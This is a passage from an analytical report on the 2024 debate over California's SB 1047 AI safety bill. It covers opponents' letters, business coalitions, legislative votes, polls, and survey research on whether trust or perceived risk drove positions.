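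These two doubts are in tension. If nobody can reliably test whether a model is dangerous, the lack of evidence is partly due to the lack of tests and is a poor reason to think the models are safe. Lofgren conceded that the risks of open models might justify the bill's precautions, but she thought current evidence suggested otherwise. She cited a July report in which a federal agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them.

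Wiener answered on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the bill addressed catastrophes such as engineered pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, whatever one thought of the risk of human extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic had named weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their own models. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon. NIST had published detailed draft guidance in July, and Wiener argued that a legislature would never pass anything if it waited for completely clear standards.

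In response to the charge that he had ignored present harms, Wiener listed nine other bills on matters such as deepfakes, discrimination and election advertising. California's legislature usually deals with a subject through many separate bills, and about 30 on AI were still moving through it that month.

Neither Lofgren nor Wiener could prove their case with evidence, because SB 1047 applied to models larger than any the public could use when Wiener introduced the bill. Lofgren was reasoning from weaker models and Wiener from forecasts. They disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. Lofgren wanted evidence of danger before the state imposed duties, while Wiener wanted developers to look for danger before they released a model.

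Lofgren also worried about the local economy. She called high technology the engine of California's prosperity and feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. Meta had just decided not to release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe. But withholding a covered model from California would not have exempted a company from testing it under SB 1047 if the company did any business in the state.

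### Khanna, Pelosi and Breed

Ro Khanna, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, issued a statement on 13 August. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reprints a passage in which he agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation but thought this bill would be ineffective and would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses. He wanted labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and antitrust provisions. These measures would do little to stop a cyberattack or a bioweapon, so Khanna was proposing to address different risks.

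Two days later, before the Assembly had voted on the bill, Khanna, Lofgren and six other House Democrats asked Newsom to veto it. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) names the others as Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. The eight repeated Lofgren's points about immature science and hypothetical risks, and warned of harm to California's economy "with very little public safety benefit". They also raised privacy, arguing that developers could hardly guarantee how people would use a model without undermining users' rights. This concern was fair for closed models, because the bill gave their developers a reason to monitor customers.

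Pelosi issued her own statement on 16 August, and Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces most of it. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and left the technical case to Lofgren and Fei-Fei Li. She devoted more space to Congress, which had consulted academics and entrepreneurs and set up a bipartisan task force led by two Californians, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte. She wrote that the review was "coming down to if and what standards" Congress should enact, conceding that Congress had not yet decided whether to regulate at all.

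Politico reported that Pelosi may also have opposed the bill because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". Her private motives are unknowable, but Lofgren, who had no such rivalry with Wiener, had made the same case against the bill nine days earlier.

Breed's letter followed on 26 August. She agreed with the bill's intent but wanted "more work" with industry, government and community groups first, according to Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*. She had good reason to keep AI companies happy, because she and other city leaders were counting on the industry to revive the rest of the local economy. Ege (2023), in *World’s AI Capital, San Francisco, Slow To Adopt AI*, reported that AI startups in the city had raised more than $11 billion in the first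 quarter of 2023, nearly half of all such investment worldwide.

A mayor in that position could oppose the bill without believing that AI is harmless or that state officials are incompetent. If companies leave, her city loses jobs and tax revenue, while most of the people the law might save from a catastrophe live elsewhere. In the inequality from the first section, C is large for San Francisco and L is only the city's share of the loss.

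### Business and free-market groups

Business groups began using the Democrats' letters almost immediately, since a Democrat's objection carried more weight in a Democratic-controlled legislature than another letter from a trade association. On 9 August, CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024) promoted Lofgren's letter to the California Chamber of Commerce's readers. The same day, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded her and joined the opposition. Its president, Maria Salinas, miscopied Lofgren's sentence about unfinished guidance, so that "which does not yet exist" described NIST itself rather than the guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna on 22 August.

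The broadest alliance signed the letter of 27 August published by the R Street Institute. The eight signatories described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum". R Street and TechFreedom are free-market think tanks, and NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies. Engine represents startups, while the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group represent local employers. Context Fund favours open AI research. The eighth signatory, Chamber of Progress, called itself center-left in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) and said that its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. The U.S. and California Chambers of Commerce did not sign this letter and campaigned separately. Further to the right, ALEC Action (2024), the advocacy arm of a conservative network of state legislators, had written against the bill in June with eight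 other organisations.

The coalition objected mainly that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and no amendment had changed that. It also called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. This research was beside the point because the first harm in the bill was a person using a model to make a weapon, and a model does not need to learn anything independently to help with that.

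The signatories also distrusted the Government Operations Agency, which would update the definition of a covered model. They argued that because the $100 million threshold depended on the average market price of cloud computing, and large customers negotiate private discounts, developers would be "subject to regulatory whim". They were right about the discounts, but the final text let developers assess those prices themselves, as long as their assessment was reasonable. Finally, they feared that California would follow Europe, whose rules they blamed for its weaker technology industry.

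| Critic | Evidence of risk | The state's competence | Federal rules | Local industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lofgren, 7 August | Too little | Nobody has reliable tests yet | Not argued | Companies may leave |
| Khanna, 13 August | Other risks are more urgent | The bill would be ineffective | Did not specify who should act | Harm to small firms |
| Eight House Democrats, 15 August | Too little | Testing methods are immature | Wanted federal control of the physical tools for making weapons | Harm to the state's economy |
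| Pelosi, 16 August | Deferred to Lofgren and Li | The bill is "ill informed" | Stressed Congress's own work | Wanted California to lead |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Too little | Large firms could influence the regulator | States should defer to Congress | Innovation may move elsewhere |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | The bill is premature | Not argued | The bill duplicates federal work | Harm to small firms |
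| Coalition of eight groups, 27 August | Harms are theoretical | The agency would act on a whim | Not argued | Harm to investment |

The open-source developers had seldom argued that the danger was small, but these critics put the lack of evidence near the centre of their case, which supports the risk explanation. They said much less about the failings of California's officials. Even Lofgren's complaint about testing applied to every government, since federal scientists had no reliable tests either. Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), came closest to doubting the state's capacity when they pointed to the "budget limitations of states like California".

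The bill's opponents would have had trouble agreeing on a replacement. Khanna wanted antitrust provisions, which a trade association of internet companies was unlikely to support. In a CalChamber (2024) statement after the veto, the California Chamber's president, Jennifer Barrera, called efforts to regulate AI safety "critical". Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress said in *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024) that the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* than with the real world. These differences did not matter in August because the opponents could seek a veto without agreeing on an alternative.

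### Would the critics have accepted the same bill from Congress?

Lofgren and Eshoo gave the fullest argument for federal regulation on 19 August, in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that House Science Committee Democrats published. Both had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act against attempts in Congress to override them, but they thought AI was different because the national interest was so large. They argued that America's lead over China was not guaranteed and that only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries. They added that a model released in another state would reach Californians through the internet anyway.

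The point about negotiation is sound, although a state law would not have stopped Washington from negotiating. The internet argument is weaker, because few companies able to spend $100 million on a model would stop doing business in California to avoid the bill. California would have had a harder time regulating people who modified models in other states, but a national law would have the same problem with people in other countries, because Americans can download a model released in China or France.

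Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that the few large companies covered by the bill would influence its regulator to protect their own power. But a federal version would have covered the same companies, which could lobby in Washington as easily as in Sacramento.

Industry associations had a more practical reason to prefer federal rules. In a spring submission to the legislature, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), they warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations". President Biden's executive order already required developers of the riskiest models to notify the federal government and share their safety test results. A company that faced different definitions of a hazardous capability in several states would spend more on compliance without necessarily making its models safer. This is a good argument for a single standard, whether strict or lenient.

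If Congress had been considering the same bill, the objections about a patchwork of state laws, California's budget and companies leaving the state would not have applied, but those about weak evidence, immature tests and open models would have. Lofgren and Eshoo would almost certainly still have opposed it, because they thought the evidence was too thin to justify so restrictive a law. To prevent chemical and biological attacks, they preferred federal control of the physical tools needed to make the weapons, which would not address cyberattacks.

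Lofgren treated the two arguments as separate. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", and that she "also" believed the federal government should handle the issue. The coalition of 27 August would have been even harder to satisfy, because it objected to regulating model development at all. It is less clear whether the U.S. Chamber of Commerce would have been satisfied. Its complaint about duplication would no longer have applied, but it also thought that open-source developers might find the requirements impossible to meet.

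Lofgren and Eshoo still supported the bill's whistleblower protections, citing a report that OpenAI had illegally barred its staff from raising safety concerns, and they welcomed the public reporting that the August amendments had added. They did not simply trust the companies to behave well, and were willing to make them more open about the risks. But they opposed making companies act on risks they considered unproven.

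#### The reply that Congress had not acted

Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". California had therefore made its own rules on privacy, social media and net neutrality. He told Fortune (2024) that the state had repeatedly filled "the void left by Congressional inaction". In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice called it "frankly surprising" that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state.

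Lofgren and Eshoo had helped to write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which led to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The science committee had also held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. Wiener was right that Congress had still given frontier developers no binding safety duties. But Congress's inaction is a reason to pass a state law only if that law would do more good than harm, and Lofgren denied that SB 1047 would.

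The veto tested the argument for federal regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had asked for the veto, urging them to pass national safeguards, including the whistleblower protections they had praised (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quoted a letter reminding members that they had cited "ongoing work in Congress" as an alternative to the bill. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing binding safety rules for frontier models. Democrats were in the minority in the House, so the failure is weak evidence that Lofgren or Pelosi had been insincere.

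A 2025 budget bill shows the risk of waiting for a federal standard. In May, the House was considering a version that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. More than 30 California legislators from both parties protested, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The Senate later removed the ban. If the ban had passed, companies would have had national consistency without any national safety rules.

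### Lobbying records and the final votes

Public records can't show how much anyone spent on fighting or promoting SB 1047. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report every quarter which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent in total, but not how much they spent on each bill. Campaign donations are even harder to connect to one vote, since donors give to candidates who vote on hundreds of bills a year.

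The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to the California Legislature's official record. Other sources give different counts. The earliest report, Ghaffary (2024), gave the Assembly vote as 41–9 on the evening of 28 August; a bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly. Wiener's office gave the Assembly vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Assembly members can add or change votes after the first count as long as the result stays the same, which probably explains most of the differences.

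Of the 48 Assembly members who voted yes, 46 were Democrats and two, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, were Republicans. The Assembly had only 15 other Republicans, so at least one of the 16 votes against came from a Democrat. Of the chamber's 62 Democrats, 16 voted no or did not vote. Rivas, whom Lofgren and Eshoo had asked to stop the bill, voted for it.

The party therefore divided largely between Congress and the state legislature. Most Democrats in the legislature thought it could regulate frontier AI, while the Democrats in Congress who spoke up thought Congress should do it. This fits the explanation that trust shaped the coalitions, but politicians also have an interest in keeping power in their own institutions.

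Republican opposition had hardened by August. Two Republicans on a Senate committee had declined to vote in May, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee's 11–3 vote on 15 August followed party lines, KQED reported. In the full Senate, votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, while votes in favour fell only from 32 to 30. The number of senators not voting fell from seven to one, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The bill therefore lost little Senate support during the summer's campaign, and senators who had not voted in May can explain most of the added opposition.

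Overriding a veto takes 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. When the legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September, it had enough support in the Senate, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short.

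## September 2024: whether risk estimates or trust separated the two sides

By mid-September 2024 almost everyone with a stake in SB 1047 had taken a side, and the group they belonged to did little to predict which one. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, judged that opinion was "roughly split" within large corporations, leading researchers and both political parties. These public positions make it possible to check whether the more worried people supported the bill or whether people with similar fears took opposite sides.

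### The extinction statement as a common measure

Some researchers estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called P(doom), but they have different outcomes in mind, so their estimates are hard to compare. The 2023 extinction statement is a cruder measure, but everyone who signed it endorsed the same sentence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers released it on 30 May 2023. That was eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so nobody can have signed it to help or harm the bill.

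More than 350 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by then, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories include people from most of the companies that later fought over the bill. Among them are the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three other OpenAI co-founders, two co-founders of Musk's xAI, and Google's senior vice president James Manyika. The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed "but notably not Meta".

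A signature shows only that someone took the danger seriously, since a person could sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The signers did not agree on any law. The statement also concerns extinction, whereas SB 1047 would have counted a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage as a critical harm, so someone could fear every harm the bill covered and still not sign.

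The table lists the signatures alongside what people and organisations said about regulators and companies. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

| Person or organisation | View of catastrophic risk | Trust in regulators | Trust in companies | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Signed; severe risks | Wrote little about their competence | Low | Support |
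| Bengio | Signed; severe risks | Wrote little about their competence | Low, because of the race for market share | Support |
| LeCun | Low; doubts that machines would want to preserve themselves | Argued mainly about the technology | Worked for Meta | Oppose |
| Ng | Low; "hypothetical harms" | Low; expected capture and zealous prosecutors | Low for closed-model companies that might lobby | Oppose |
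| Li | Put bias and deepfakes first | Not argued | Feared that universities would depend on large companies | Oppose |
| OpenAI | Altman signed | Preferred federal bodies | Pointed to its own commitments | Oppose |
| Google | Hassabis and Manyika signed | Complained of the burden, not of the officials | Had its own safety policy | Oppose |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed; serious misuse possible in one to three years | Low for a new state agency | High for their knowledge, low for their incentives | Measured support |
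| Musk | Called for a pause in 2023; a risk to the public | Had fought federal regulators | Was suing OpenAI | Support |
| SAG-AFTRA | Mentioned bioweapons, but mainly feared stolen likenesses | Wanted the state to act | Low | Support |
| Lofgren | Too little evidence | Higher for federal bodies | Wanted protection for whistleblowers | Oppose |

### Where fear predicts the position

Among the prominent scientists, fear of AI predicts positions on the bill very well. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the statement and backed the bill, while LeCun and Ng dismissed the danger and opposed it. Li is a less clear case. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes her warning that SB 1047 would "cripple public sector and academic AI research", which someone could believe whatever they thought of the danger.

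LeCun, Hinton and Bengio did their prize-winning work in the same field and understood the technology equally well, so ignorance doesn't explain their disagreement. One possible explanation is that they estimated the risk differently.

But self-interest predicts the scientists' positions just as well. LeCun worked for Meta, Ng ran an investment fund and Li had founded a startup, while Bengio and Russell were professors and Hinton had left Google. Their interests could have shaped their views, or their views could have shaped their careers, since a scientist who thinks AI is safe will be more willing to build a company on it. Six people are too few to settle the question, particularly when they became famous in this debate partly by disagreeing.

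### Where fear fails

Risk estimates most clearly fail to explain the companies' positions. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the same one-sentence statement on AI risk, and each led a laboratory that SB 1047 would probably have covered. One could object that Hassabis ran only Google's AI laboratory and did not decide what Google told legislators. But Manyika, who held a senior post in the parent company, also signed, which partly answers the objection.

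In their letters, Anthropic and OpenAI differed on how far companies would manage the danger without a law. Anthropic wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives, while OpenAI cited its voluntary commitments as evidence of progress. Neither the signatures nor the cost of compliance can easily explain this difference, so it is the best evidence in the table that trust separated the two sides.

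Fear also doesn't explain why many supporters backed the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the parents' groups and Economic Security California Action had taken no prominent position on extinction. Adam Conover rejected the idea of a robot uprising but backed the bill. For Musk, fear and trust are hard to separate. He had warned about AI for years, but the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that Musk endorsed the bill days after discussing it with Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety and had helped write the bill.

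Trust in regulators alone is not a good predictor of who supported the bill. Hardly anyone in the table expressed much confidence in California's officials, and Anthropic came around to the bill while still worrying about them. Doubt that companies would police themselves is a better predictor, because every supporter expressed some version of it. But Ng and Li, who opposed the bill, also worried about the power of large companies, and someone who distrusts both the companies and the state has to decide which is worse.

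Politicians are harder to judge because their interests are less visible. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in Congress, signed the extinction statement and was not among the nine who came out against SB 1047. Lovely added up donations from the top 20 career contributors to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, the three who represented parts of Silicon Valley. AI companies and investors, along with their employees, had given more than $2.7 million, and software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. Together, this was nearly half of the total, but anyone representing Silicon Valley would receive a lot of money from people who work there.

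### What public letters can show

Most of the table is based on letters and statements that people wrote to persuade a legislature or a governor, so these are weak evidence of what the writers believed. Some claims were plainly exaggerated. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* quotes a warning that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

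OpenAI and others had publicly warned that companies might leave California or withhold models. Several researchers at leading AI companies scoffed at this when Lovely asked them privately, and one called it "complete nonsense". Another wrote to him that the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad". Lovely sympathised with the bill and did not name these researchers, so they may not represent their colleagues.

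The side a person takes can also shape their stated beliefs about risk. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on the Lawfare podcast that SB 1047 "became a litmus test". If supporting the bill showed which side a person was on, some people may have picked a side first and adopted its view of the danger afterwards. Their risk estimates would then match their positions on the bill without having caused them.

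### Polls on the bill

Pollsters asked about SB 1047 at least seven times between May and September 2024. Support ranged from 28 to 78 per cent, mostly because the questions were worded differently. The polls are therefore not clearly a better guide to belief than the letters, even though most voters did not sell AI models and would not have had to comply with the bill.

#### Questions from the sponsors

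The political arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Interviewers described a proposal requiring "California companies developing the next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them before release. If testing showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The Attorney General could hold the company accountable if it did not comply. Respondents heard no argument against the proposal, and 77 per cent supported it.

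YouGov asked almost the same question in September for another sponsor. The Economic Security Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports that this time 78 per cent were in favour, 12 per cent against and 10 per cent unsure. The respondents were voters from across the United States, most of whom could not vote in California.

The sponsor's press release, the Economic Security Project's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), used a different figure. It came from a follow-up question on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, which YouGov reported as 80 per cent to 20, without a "not sure" answer. If nobody who had already expressed a view changed sides, only about a fifth of the unsure respondents chose "sign it" and the rest "reject it", which suggests some reluctance that the headline figure does not show.

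#### The Chamber of Commerce's question

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a very different result just before the final votes. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) reported that 28 per cent of likely voters supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to "determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups might face fines of "tens of millions of dollars" if they ignored "orders from state bureaucrats". The question ended with a warning about companies leaving the state and gave no argument in favour of the bill.

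A small startup would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's thresholds and owed no such fines. The mention of a new agency was fairer, since the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division when Rosenblatt's firm ran the survey. The legislature had removed the division by the time the Chamber promoted the result. The Chamber told Lovely that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener replied that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

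The sponsors' question was one-sided too, but it was closer to the text. Its main fault was to leave out the costs.

#### Questions that gave both sides

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, asked Californians about the bill several times. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from July, respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents expected "needless" red tape and harm to small and open-source developers. Support was 59 per cent and opposition 20 per cent. Support was 65 per cent in early August, according to AIPI's *Poll*, and 70 per cent later that month. The first increase is within the two surveys' combined sampling error of about seven points, so it may not reflect a change of opinion.

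Critics complained that AIPI's questions favoured the bill, so in September AIPI wrote a new survey with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill. The question in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It included both the fear of bioweapons and the argument that the bill would concentrate power and harm open-source AI. In the survey, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. This is the most trustworthy of the polls because an opponent helped to write the question.

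| Pollster | Who paid for or wrote it | Date in 2024 | Sample | Arguments given | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety's political arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | For | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Both | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Both | 65% | 25% |
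| Rosenblatt | California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Against | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered U.S. voters | For | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI | AIPI and Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both | 62% | 25% |

The gap between the sponsors' 77 per cent and the Chamber's 28 per cent is far too large to be explained by sampling error, which was three or four points in each survey. Many respondents probably formed their opinion from the paragraph the survey gave them.

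#### What the polls show about trust

The July survey also asked about parts of the bill separately. Californians were much surer that they wanted safety measures than that they wanted a new office to oversee them. Requiring safety measures had 74 per cent support, with 5 per cent opposed and 20 per cent unsure. Creating the office, the Frontier Model Division, had 53 per cent support, with 13 per cent opposed and 34 per cent unsure.

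They were still less hostile to state power than the companies were. In early August, 56 per cent wanted to keep the division and 16 per cent wanted to remove it. AIPI also found that 69 per cent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17 per cent preferred liability only after a catastrophe, which AIPI called Anthropic's framework. That description simplified Anthropic's proposal, which would have let the state act earlier in a few cases.

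In the Binder survey, 66 per cent of voters did not trust AI developers to focus adequately on safety, and 25 per cent did. Even people in the technology industry favoured the bill, by 64 per cent to 17 in July, according to AIPI's *New Poll*. That group includes far more than the few companies that train frontier models, so the poll is weak evidence about employees of OpenAI or Google.

The survey Ball helped write contains a small test of trust in the people making the arguments. When respondents chose between the two sides' arguments, 61 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans agreed with the supporters. Another question named people on each side, including Musk for the bill and Pelosi against it. Agreement with the supporters fell to 50 per cent among Democrats but stayed about the same among Republicans, at 47 per cent. The questions differed in other ways, and the party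 samples were small. Still, the results fit the idea that some voters used familiar names to judge a law they knew little about.

Wording also affected answers about federal regulation. Rosenblatt found that 51 per cent thought AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25 per cent at the state level, but he asked this straight after the Chamber's description of SB 1047. When AIPI and Ball asked whether California should lead "if Congress remains inactive", 47 per cent wanted the state to lead and 34 per cent wanted only federal rules. Many voters apparently preferred federal regulation in principle but did not want to wait for Congress.

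### A direct comparison of trust and perceived risk

None of these polls compared how well fear and trust each predicted support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for AI regulation in general. It used a survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July 2023, whose sample matched the census on age, education, ethnicity, gender, income and region.

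They measured most attitudes on scales from 1 to 7 and averaged several questions for each:

- *Perceived risk*: whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and whether it might harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations.
- *Trust in government*: how far the respondent trusted governments as part of the AI system, and whether governments had the power to regulate AI and could do so effectively.
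- *Trust in AI companies*: how far the respondent trusted companies, and whether developers put safety over profits and could control their systems.
- *Trust in AI technology*: trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.

Bullock and colleagues then measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. They also measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on the data centres that could train it, and on sentient AI. They expected trust in government and perceived risk to increase support for both kinds of policy, and trust in companies and in the technology to reduce it.

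For each policy they fitted an equation of this form:

support = b₁ × trust in government + b₂ × trust in companies + b₃ × trust in AI + b₄ × perceived risk + controls + error

The researchers controlled for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and exposure to AI. They fitted the two equations together, using seemingly unrelated regression, because people who favoured slowing AI also tended to favour bans. Each coefficient is the change in support, measured in standard deviations, when one attitude rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. A standard deviation measures how far answers typically fall from the average.

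| Predictor | Slowing AI, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

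The controls alone explained only 6 to 8 per cent of the variation. Adding the trust measures raised that share a great deal, and adding perceived risk raised it again. All the predictions held except that trust in companies no longer reduced support for bans once the equation included perceived risk.

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI. All else equal, a person who perceived one standard deviation more risk scored about 0.76 points higher on the seven-point support scale. The same difference in trust in government predicted support about 0.25 points higher, and in trust in companies about 0.22 points lower. For the general public, then, the study is evidence against the claim that trust matters more than perceived risk.

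#### How far trust works through fear

Trust may still matter more than the final coefficients show. The effect of trust in companies on support for slowing AI shrank from −0.27 to −0.14 when the researchers added perceived risk. They suggested that trust in companies may matter mostly through its effect on perceived risk. Someone who thinks OpenAI is careless, for example, has a reason to expect more accidents. If distrust does raise perceived risk in this way, controlling for perceived risk removes part of distrust's effect from the estimate.

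Conversely, people who are frightened of AI may come to distrust those building it. A survey that measures both at the same time cannot show which causes the other, and Bullock and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested causes.

The result for government is more fragile. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government asked about governments' power or effectiveness rather than trust. When the researchers used only the question that asked directly about trust, the coefficient in the full equation fell to 0.08 for both policies. Before any adjustment, people who trusted government more were less keen on slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust companies and the technology, and the positive effect of trust in government appears only in comparisons of people whose other kinds of trust are equal. The typical supporter of regulation therefore does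 not have great faith in the state.

SB 1047 was also less restrictive than the policies in the study, since it was not meant to slow or ban AI. A person might need to be very frightened to support a ban on smarter-than-human AI but only mildly worried to support a safety test, so perceived risk could be a weaker predictor of support for a bill like SB 1047.

### Trust in surveys before and after the bill

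Low trust in government predated SB 1047. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Only 26 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 41 per cent for technology companies. Respondents had the least confidence in Facebook, shortly after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of its data. Yet 82 per cent wanted AI or robots to be carefully managed.

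Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in various institutions did not predict support for *developing* AI. This does not contradict the 2023 results, because someone can want AI both developed and regulated. They also described earlier international research in which distrustful people wanted more regulation even when they thought their government was corrupt. That would help explain why SB 1047's supporters wrote so much about the companies' faults and so little about the state's abilities, since people who feel unprotected may ask for a law without believing officials will enforce it well.

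More recent surveys show a similar mixture. In *California AI Compass*, a survey of Californians, 70 per cent wanted strong, enforceable AI laws, and respondents trusted the state government considerably more than the federal government. Many also suspected that companies had already captured their legislators. "Are their campaigns funded by these companies?" one asked. A year after the SB 1047 fight, Carnegie California (2025) found anxiety and uncertainty about AI's effects among residents.

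Voters outside California also support state action on AI. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 73 per cent of voters in May 2025 wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, whereas Rosenblatt had made people choose between the two. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported that a majority of Massachusetts voters wanted their state to lead on safety standards instead of waiting for others. Wanting state rules is only indirect evidence of trust in state officials, since some of these voters may simply have given up on Congress.

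### Why organised groups may differ from the public

People who follow politics professionally can want different policies from voters even when nobody pays them to. Politico's *Poll shows California policy influencers want harsher social media laws than voters* (2025) compared about 500 subscribers to its professional news service with 1,445 registered voters. Blocking students from social media at school was favoured by 67 per cent of the subscribers and half of the voters.

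A more important difficulty for SB 1047 is that perceived risk may vary much less among the heads of the leading laboratories, who signed the same statement, than among the public. Perceived risk can strongly predict the public's positions because the public ranges from people with no fear of AI to people who expect extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratory heads differ by 0.2 standard deviations in perceived risk and by 2 in trust in government. With the study's coefficients, the difference in fear would change support for slowing AI by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the difference in trust would change it by about 0.3. Trust would then matter more between these two, even though fear matters more in the population as a whole.

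Differences in risk estimates may explain some disagreements over the bill better than others, which could reconcile much of the evidence. LeCun and Hinton disagreed enormously about the danger, and that can explain why they took opposite sides. Altman and Amodei apparently disagreed much less about it, so trust or interest may explain more of their split. Applying a coefficient from a survey of voters to either pair would be a mistake.

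Organisations also answer to people whom a survey doesn't reach, such as OpenAI's investors and SAG-AFTRA's members. When a company decides its position, it may side with its lawyers or lobbyists over its researchers.

Finally, voters had little reason to act on their poll answers. In AIPI's July survey, 47 per cent of Californians said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. A startup that feared losing access to open models had much more reason to write to the governor than a voter who had first heard of the bill in a poll.

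## 29 September 2024: Newsom's veto and its reasoning

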